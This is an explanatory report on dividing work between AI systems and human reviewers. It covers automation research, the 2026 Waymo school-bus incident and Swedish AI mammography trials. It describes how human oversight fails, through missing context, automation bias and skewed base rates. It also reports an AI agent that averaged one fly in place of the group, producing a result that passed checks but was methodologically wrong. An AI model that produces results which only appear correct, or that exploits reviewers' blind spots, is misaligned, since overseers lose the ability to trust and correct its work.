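# Dividing tasks between AI and people: what human reviewers miss when they see only part of the work

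## How work is divided between AI and people, and what context a reviewer needs

Human oversight of AI means having people check, correct or approve what AI systems produce. When these systems were weak, a person did most of the job and consulted the AI occasionally. In many workplaces, the AI now does most of the job, such as reading a scan or writing code, and a person does the rest, which is called the residual task. This may involve only answering one question or approving one draft.

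Small residual tasks are cheap, many people can do them at once, and someone with a single paragraph to check can read it closely. But the reviewer lacks much of the context, meaning the information outside the fragment that bears on whether the fragment, or the whole, is right. Hospitals and software firms already face this trade-off. It also matters for scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI help so that people can supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Several of these methods depend on decomposition, or breaking a task into subtasks that people or machines can do or check separately. Factored cognition takes decomposition furthest. It is the idea that many workers who each see only a small, self-contained piece can together do hard thinking.

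### Four ways of dividing the work

Routing is deciding which cases or subtasks go to a person and which stay with the AI. Many systems route by the AI's stated confidence. The AI can settle the cases it is confident about and pass the others, complete, to a person. For example, a program might clear most X-rays and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. The doctor has all the information about the doubtful cases but never sees the ones the program got wrong with high confidence.

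Another option is for the AI to do the whole job and mark the parts worth checking, such as six lines in a long program. The reviewer can read the rest, but the marks are meant to make that unnecessary. A reviewer who reads only the marked lines will miss errors in the others. They will also miss cross-part errors, which show only when someone compares two or more parts of the work. For example, one function may return a distance in metres while another expects feet, and each looks fine by itself.

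The AI can also split a job into subtasks, complete most of them and put the rest to a person as separate questions. This arrangement can hide the most from the person, who may see only a question about the job and not the job itself. If the AI has split the job badly, the finished work will be faulty even if the person answers correctly.

Finally, the AI may draft everything and ask for approval. The reviewer then sees the whole product but little of the work behind it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes what this can hide, using fieldwork in a computational biology lab. Researchers there asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average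 speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they went back over the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, a program may route a case to a person with a draft attached and a passage highlighted. How much context the person gets is to some extent a separate choice. A designer can put the full record next to the flagged line, but reading the record takes time, and the purpose of flagging is usually to save time.

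### Bainbridge and the leftover task

The complaint about leftover work is much older than today's AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made it about chemical plants and flight decks. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", chosen neither because people are good at them nor because they make sense together, and often has little support in doing them.

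Two duties usually remain for the operator, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge found an irony in each. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something has gone wrong, but an operator who has spent months watching has had no practice. An operator who is out of practice overshoots where a practised one would bring the process to a new level with a few smooth actions. The process then swings back and forth, and the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the handling was clumsy.

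Watching an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to make them better and faster than the operator can, with more variables in play. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make a decision, it is hard to say on what grounds the human should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

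Bainbridge thought it insufficient to give people and machines the tasks each does best, an approach engineers know as the Fitts list, because it ignores how the human and machine parts fit together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, later made much the same criticism of designers who consider only what the computer can do. That method leaves the operator with "a fragmented task set", which is also difficult to train for.

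Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples and reports no experiment of her own. The operators she describes had to think while the process they were controlling kept changing, whereas someone reviewing a draft letter can usually stop and read. Her warnings about operators being slow to take over therefore apply only loosely to reviewing AI output. Her point that people are left with an arbitrary set of tasks after automation applies better, since it does not depend on time pressure.

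### An experiment on losing track

Operators who no longer run a process themselves are slow to notice when it goes wrong and slow to fix it, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) investigated the cause in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: people decided alone, the system advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they objected, or it did everything. Then the expert system failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

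One example task comes from an earlier study, *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993). A driver who is running late can afford four gallons of petrol. The freeway would take 2 hours 10 minutes and 4.2 gallons, a two-lane highway 2 hours 30 minutes and 3.2 gallons, and a smaller road just over three hours and 3.0 gallons. The system favours the highway, which is the fastest route the driver can afford.

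In the 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris measured how long people took to decide after the failure, and also their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. People with low awareness tended to decide slowly after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on the level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively solving a problem to passively receiving someone else's solution. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), a study of self-driving cars, cites their work to show that passive operators can still be aware of the basic information but understand it less. Showing those operators the same information again would not have helped much, because they already had it.

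Later experiments suggest that which part of a job a person keeps matters more than how much of it they keep. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, in four ten-minute trials, under ten different divisions of labour. In two of the trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the students what was going on. Students cleared the most boxes when they planned and the computer carried out the plan, and fewer when they and the computer came up with the options jointly. *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), also with thirty participants, found that people who no longer carried out the actions recovered worse when the automation failed, but that awareness was higher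 when the computer chose between options.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) reports a related effect in twelve professional pilots, who flew a simulated task in which a computer found and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the decision to fire than when the computer fired as well. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies on the degree of automation as having "somewhat mixed results", and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, warn of a frustrating gap between what models of automation levels predict and what operators do in real life. It seems safe to conclude that passive checking can weaken understanding, but we can't tell from a box-clearing game how much understanding, say, a lawyer would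 lose when approving a contract written by an AI.

The experiments also clarify the phrase "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person can act on the system, from an information loop, in which the person knows what is happening. It interprets the 1995 paper as being about information. Someone who must press "approve" before anything happens is fully in the control loop but may know little about what is happening.

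### What goes missing

A reviewer can lose context in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The most obvious problem is that relevant facts are not on the screen. Endsley and Kiris's 1993 study gives a cockpit example. Pilots used to know which sensor a reading came from, and so how far to trust it. An expert system that merges the readings before making a recommendation hides the source of each reading, which the pilot may need to know later in the flight. The system can display its own confidence instead, but among the 45 pilots and 45 students in the study, this changed how long people took but generally not which option they chose.

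Missing facts also cause cross-part errors. In one lab task that Passi and Singh describe, an AI agent has to label a fly's leg as planted or swinging in each frame of a video. It needs one file of leg speeds and another that records when the fly is walking. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so a reviewer who sees only the plot cannot find the mistake. The remedy is to show the reviewer both files or run a check that compares them.

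When another person or an AI does the earlier steps, the reviewer also misses the understanding that comes from doing them. Bainbridge noted that operators on manually run plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This gave them predictions and half-made decisions, which no list of current readings contains. Giving a reviewer the full record does not replace this understanding. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating AI agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. The log contained every fact, but a reviewer would have had to read the equivalent of a research paper to check one line of output. It helps to have the reviewer do some of the earlier work, or to allow time for catching up.

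Third, reviewers lose sight of the base rate, meaning how common errors are in the work as a whole. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the AI sends a person the 100 outputs it is least sure of, of which 40 are wrong. The reviewer sees an error rate of 40%, but the rate among the 900 outputs that nobody reviews is about 7%. A reviewer who sees only these 100 outputs may think the AI is much worse than it is and reject sound work. They also can't notice if the AI starts to fail on the cases it keeps.

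Selection can also help the reviewer. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review, reports a striking positive correlation between how often a signal occurs and how reliably people detect it. Reviewers should therefore stay more alert when errors are common in their queue than when they are very rare. The evidence comes from a simple laboratory task of responding to signals, so it supports this idea but does not show how strong the effect would be in skilled review.

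### Other reasons people miss errors

People can miss an AI's mistake even when they have all the context they need. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give contrary evidence too little weight. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a cockpit experiment in which the computer sometimes prompted participants to do the wrong thing. They erred 65% of the time, although the flight instruments contradicted the prompt. When the computer failed to alert them to something the gauges clearly showed, they erred about 41% of the time. People working without a computer missed 3% of the same events. More information would have done little to prevent these errors, because the instruments already showed what participants needed to know.

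Fatigue and wandering attention also have this effect. Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which participants caught more than 70% of engine faults when they checked by hand. They caught substantially fewer when automation did the checking and they had other tasks. Their detection did not fall when supervising the automation was their only job, so the drop depended on where they put their attention. Pay and motivation also matter. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have found that the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

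Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The worry has persisted as machines have improved. National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats the "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automation there is and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over.

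These causes are easy to confuse because in each case a person has approved a wrong output. One way to tell them apart is to ask what change would have prevented the miss. If the reviewer would have caught the error after seeing a second document, they lacked context. If they would have caught it by answering before the AI's suggestion appeared, the cause was automation bias. If they would have caught it after a rest, the cause was fatigue. To show that narrow tasks cause misses, an experiment therefore has to keep the reviewers, their time and the AI's suggestions the same, and vary only how much of the surrounding work people see. When a workplace brings in AI, several of these things usually change at once.

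### Measuring what the reviewer adds

The correction rate, which is how often the human answer is right when the AI's is wrong, is a better measure of oversight than overall accuracy. Overall accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the usual measure of a human-AI pair, but it can be badly misleading when used to judge oversight.

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half its mistakes without introducing any, the pair is right 95% of the time. Suppose a better model is right 95% of the time, but the reviewer has grown complacent or lacks context and corrects only a fifth of its mistakes. The pair is now right 96% of the time. A manager looking at that figure would be pleased, but the correction rate has dropped from 50% to 20%, and the weaker human check will matter when the AI fails in a new and damaging way.

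Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. A reviewer who fixes 50 wrong answers and overturns 50 right ones leaves accuracy unchanged. So the correction rate should be reported alongside a figure for the right answers the reviewer overturns. Together they show whether there is complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI do better together than either does alone. This requires them to make different mistakes. Experimenters who give people the subtasks an AI is unsure of can measure correction rates directly, because they know the right answers in advance.

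### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between the gains and losses of narrow review. An AI produces 1,000 outputs, each made of several parts, and 100 are wrong. Of these, 60 have an error within one part and the other 40 have cross-part errors.

A reviewer who reads every output in full, but less closely, catches 50 of the 100 errors. A second reviewer sees only the part of each output that the AI picks as most doubtful. This reviewer reads closely and catches 90% of the errors in that part, but none of the errors that span parts. If the AI picks the faulty part 70% of the time, the second reviewer catches about 38 of the 60 errors that lie within a single part (60 × 0.7 × 0.9).

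| Reviewer | Errors within a part caught (of 60) | Cross-part errors caught (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole, catches half of each kind | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sees one part, AI picks correctly 70% of the time | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Sees one part, AI picks correctly 93% of the time | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Sees one part, AI always picks correctly | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The narrow reviewer breaks even, catching 50 of the 100 errors, when the AI picks the faulty part about 93% of the time (50 divided by 54). With perfect picking, the reviewer catches only four more. The result also depends on the mix of errors. With perfect picking, the narrow reviewer catches 90% of the errors that lie within a part, so about 56 of the 100 must be of this kind for the reviewer to catch 50. If more than about 44 are cross-part errors, the narrow reviewer cannot break even however well the AI picks, because those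 errors aren't visible in any single part.

The correction rate is 50% with whole review and 38% with narrow review at 70% picking. If neither reviewer makes a correct output wrong, final accuracy is 95% with whole review and 93.8% with narrow review, a difference that looks negligible on a dashboard.

The example understates the value of narrow review because it gives both reviewers time to get through all 1,000 outputs, and reading one part is normally quicker than reading the whole output. Suppose it takes half as long, and there are only enough paid hours for the narrow reviewer to finish. In those hours, the narrow reviewer catches 38 errors, while the other reviewer reads 500 whole outputs and catches about 25. At 70% picking, narrow review catches more errors whenever it takes less than about three-quarters as long as whole review.

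It may also be too generous because the 70% depends on the AI's doubts being a fair guide to where its errors are, and a model may be most confident where it has misunderstood something. The totals also count all errors alike. At the break-even point both reviewers catch 50, but the narrow reviewer misses all 40 cross-part errors and the other misses only 20. If cross-part errors are the more harmful ones, such as a drug dose that is correct on one page but dangerous given the allergy recorded on another, the narrow reviewer is the worse choice despite the equal totals.

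## A robotaxi asks a remote worker one yes-or-no question

Driverless taxis leave some people with a very small task. When the car's software can't resolve something, it sends a question to a worker in a distant office. On 12 January 2026, one of these workers gave a wrong answer, and a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on. The main source on the case is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

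### The stop on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided road to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

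Accounts differ on what led to the question. The Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) says the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask. The NTSB does not make that link and gives no times for the first three cars, the question or the answer. It does place one passing car just before the agent's "No", and the order of its account suggests that four cars had passed by then.

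### How remote assistance works

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents respond to specific requests from the driving software rather than continuously watching any vehicle, and the software can use or reject their answers. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. An agent will therefore usually not have been watching the scene before a request arrives, and will lack the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's plant operators got by arriving early for their shifts.

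The software also determines what the agent is asked. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes cars and agents communicating mainly by question and answer. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones may ask which lane they are meant to close. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention when needed feels needlessly alarmist*. Agents can also request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Some of their work goes beyond guiding the car. The NTSB found that when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica later that January, an agent in Novi called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb.

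Waymo says its agents can see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and can use a rewind function. The camera feeds matter most for catching mistakes, because the 3D picture comes from the car's own perception. If the software has misread a bus, the picture may repeat the error. Waymo does not state in either of its two accounts how long an agent has, or usually takes, to answer.

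While it waits, the car keeps using its own sensors, and the situation may clear up before anyone replies. Waymo says the software also weighs the answer when it comes. In Senate testimony that Futurism reported, the company called the human reply "just one additional input".

Senator Ed Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote workers, and all seven told him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident "casts doubt on this claim" because the car followed a wrong answer. Markey is a critic of the industry and was preparing legislation on remote workers when the inquiry came out, but the NTSB's sequence of events supports the criticism on this point.

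The companies' assurance is probably sound for some dangers and weak for others. If an agent proposes a path and a child steps into it, the car can detect the child and brake. But a car that asks whether a bus has active signals presumably asks because its software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote workers step in. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can work out how often its agents get such questions right.

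### Did the worker lack context?

The evidence doesn't establish that the agent in the Austin case failed because they saw too little. The NTSB has not said what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it or why the agent answered "No", and it has not yet named a probable cause.

The question was narrow, but nearly everything needed to answer it was at the scene. A remote worker with a working camera feed only had to look for flashing lights and two extended arms on a bus across the road. With the fruit-fly plot, a reviewer could find the error only by comparing two files.

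An agent who considered facts from outside the picture would still have had reason to check again before answering "No". It was a Monday morning at school pick-up time, Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars kept passing school buses, and Austin's school district had been complaining for weeks. The prompt was also worded as a request for a description, with no mention of what the car would do next. A worker who reads "is this a school bus with active signals?" may take less care than one who reads "may the car drive past these children?" But agents may know from training what their answers lead to, and Waymo has not published what this one knew.

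The video may also have been poor. The three cars that passed in the westbound lane drove between the Waymo and the bus and could have briefly blocked the view. Strobing lights are also dark between flashes, so a frozen image might show them as off. In an earlier case, after a Waymo drove around a school bus in Atlanta in 2025, the company said the lights and stop sign were not visible from where the car approached, Claims Journal (2025) reported. In Austin, however, the car was facing the bus from the opposite lanes, and the stop arms were on the side nearer to it.

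Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, and whether the agent had a US driving licence. Neither seems a likely cause. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The agents without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The question was also about what the bus was displaying, so answering it required no knowledge of Texas law.

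Inattention would also explain the answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora, a driverless-truck company, tries to prevent it among remote workers on 12-hour shifts, through fatigue training and limits on phones and conversation at their desks. Waymo's agents may work under different conditions.

The other drivers may have misled the agent, though this explanation fits worst with the idea that the agent lacked context. Several cars had just driven past the bus, as one would expect if its signals were off. If this swayed the agent, seeing more of the scene caused the error, and a close-up of the bus alone would have worked better. Passing cars are poor evidence about a bus's signals because many drivers pass illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passings of school buses in a year.

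A timestamped recording of the agent's screen would rule out several of these explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had already asked Waymo for such recordings from earlier school-bus incidents. In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the Austin case still had only the preliminary account. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028. Koopman also warns against guessing the root cause before the report is out.

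### Buses passed without a reported human error

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the agent in Novi gave the wrong answer. Austin's school district counted 19 cases between the start of the school year and late November, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). The count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. Investigators have reported a wrong answer from a remote worker in only one of these cases, the incident on 12 January.

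Waymo traced many of the autumn cases to its software. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

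Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers do. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses after the software fix. Austin ISD counted five passings after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. A late update does not explain the passing on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. In November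 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

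These numbers make it hard to blame the remote worker for the wider problem. Faults in the software were causing cars to pass buses, and better-informed remote workers could not have helped when the car sent them no question. Still, remote workers may have been involved in some of the passings that came after the fix. NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses, but the public record does not contain a full answer.

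The record also overrepresents failures. Koopman points out that so many reports come from Austin because its school buses have cameras that catch cars driving past the stop arms. When an agent correctly answers "Yes", the car stays put and the camera has no violation to record. The published figures therefore don't show how many passings agents prevented, which may be many more than they caused.

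### How one answer undid a correct stop

On 12 January the car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did, and it might have stayed there until the bus folded in its stop arms if the agent had never replied. It set off after a one-word reply from the agent in Michigan. The recall describes a similar pattern in the autumn, when cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too early because of a calculation about blocking traffic. In both cases the car responded correctly at first, but too little was needed to make it move again.

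The November fix may not have helped after the agent answered "No". It stops the software from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus "with its red lights flashing and/or the stop arm extended". If the software accepted the agent's answer, it would presumably have treated the bus as having no active signals, and the fix would not have applied.

Because the agent described the scene and the software chose what to do, no person decided to drive past the bus. A "No" to that question can also mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that it is one with its signals off. Asking about the bus and its signals separately would have forced the agent to consider the signals on their own, and an agent who had already identified a school bus might have looked harder at its lights.

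A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty car waiting a little longer. That is a reason to require more evidence for "No" than for "Yes", for instance by requiring a second agent to agree. If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 times, both would be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 expected from independent mistakes, because a blurred picture or a line of passing cars could mislead both. It might be better for the car to wait until its own cameras detect the stop arms folding.

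Waiting can also cause problems, which is why Waymo designed its cars to get out of the way. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of the company's robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco. A car that needed more than one person's word before moving would sometimes do the same. At a school bus, though, the wait normally ends when the children are aboard and the driver folds in the bus's arms.

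## Breast screening: radiologists who read after, or alongside, an AI

The Waymo agent answered one question about a street, but radiologists who screen for breast cancer with an AI usually still judge whole scans. The AI affects which scans they read, how many colleagues read the same ones and what they expect to find. The evidence here is also far better than it is for robotaxis, because two Swedish trials together covered more than 160,000 women.

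### Double reading, and where an AI fits in

A screening mammogram is a set of X-rays, normally two views of each breast. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, each reader marks it normal or abnormal without seeing the other's verdict. If either marks it abnormal, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment.

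The second reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), these radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

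Even with two readers, screening misses some cancers. A cancer found between two screening rounds is called an interval cancer. Some of these did not show on the last scan, but Lång and colleagues report that about 20–30% had highly suspicious signs on it when researchers looked again. The number of interval cancers is therefore a rough guide to how much the readers missed.

An AI can replace one of the two radiologists. It can also sort the scans, so that the riskiest get two human readers and the rest get one. Or it can remove the scans it classifies as normal, so that no radiologist sees them.

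### MASAI: an AI decides how many people look

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score throughout. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more, but under the protocol, radiologists were to turn on these marks only after going through the images without them.

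*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which covered interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
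|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. That difference could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

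Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade of these, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that none of the trial's reports measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

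The radiologists often went against the AI's suggestion. They were told to recall women whose scans the AI rated in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI in the trial, 490 scans fell into this group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer.

MASAI changed several things at once. Most scans had one reader instead of two, and the AI gave every scan a risk score and added marks to the higher-risk ones. The trial shows that the combination worked, but not how much each change contributed. It also used only one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, at a single reading centre where most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience.

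### ScreenTrustCAD: an AI as one of the readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial, two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read the scans of all 55,581 women without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and could then see the AI's findings. This design let Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, work out what each combination of readers would have found.

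| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The mixed pair did well because the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. Of the 269 cancers, the AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had passed as normal, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had passed. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would remove 100,000 radiologist readings and add about 1,560 discussions for every 100,000 women screened.

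A radiologist and the AI together flagged 21% more scans than two radiologists did, but after the discussions there were 4% fewer recalls. The radiologists in those discussions may have been too quick to dismiss the AI's flags. They recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by a radiologist, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. A follow-up by the same team, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that among the women they did recall, cancer was more common when the flag came from the AI than when it came from a radiologist. This would happen if the radiologists needed stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags, but also if those flags were more accurate.

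Every woman received whatever care the three readers' combined findings led to, so the trial cannot show which combination of readers would have resulted in fewer interval cancers. MASAI provides the stronger evidence on that point.

With AI alone doing the first reading, screening found 246 cancers with about half the recalls, but radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged. Dembrower and colleagues say that before any programme relies on this approach, someone must take account of earlier mammograms and of clinical information such as symptoms and previous cancers.

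### What filtering does to the remaining scans

No one in MASAI removed scans altogether. But in the first report, Lång and colleagues list the cancers that radiologists found at each risk level among the first women screened with AI, and these numbers can be used to estimate what a filter would have done.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
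| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Filtering out every scan that scored 7 or less would have removed about three-quarters of the scans, including those of six of the 244 cancers. Cancer would have been about four times as common in the remaining scans, at roughly 26 per 1,000.

The six cancers are only the ones that somebody found. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), ran the version of the AI used in MASAI on old scans. The AI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. The other 55% would have been among the scans that get less human attention, or none if the filter is strict enough.

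Results with chest X-rays show how much the number of missed abnormal images can depend on the threshold for setting images aside. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which an AI set aside normal images. The share set aside ranged from 15% to 99.8%. On average the systems caught 97.8% of abnormal images, but the one that set aside 99.8% missed a third of the abnormal images.

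Filtering also changes how people read the scans they still get. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In an ordinary screening list, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with this shadow has about a 5% chance of cancer. Among scans with a risk score of 10, where one woman in 14 has cancer, the chance is about 43%. Among scans scoring 1 to 7, it is about 0.2%. So a reader who knows which list they are reading should treat the same shadow differently.

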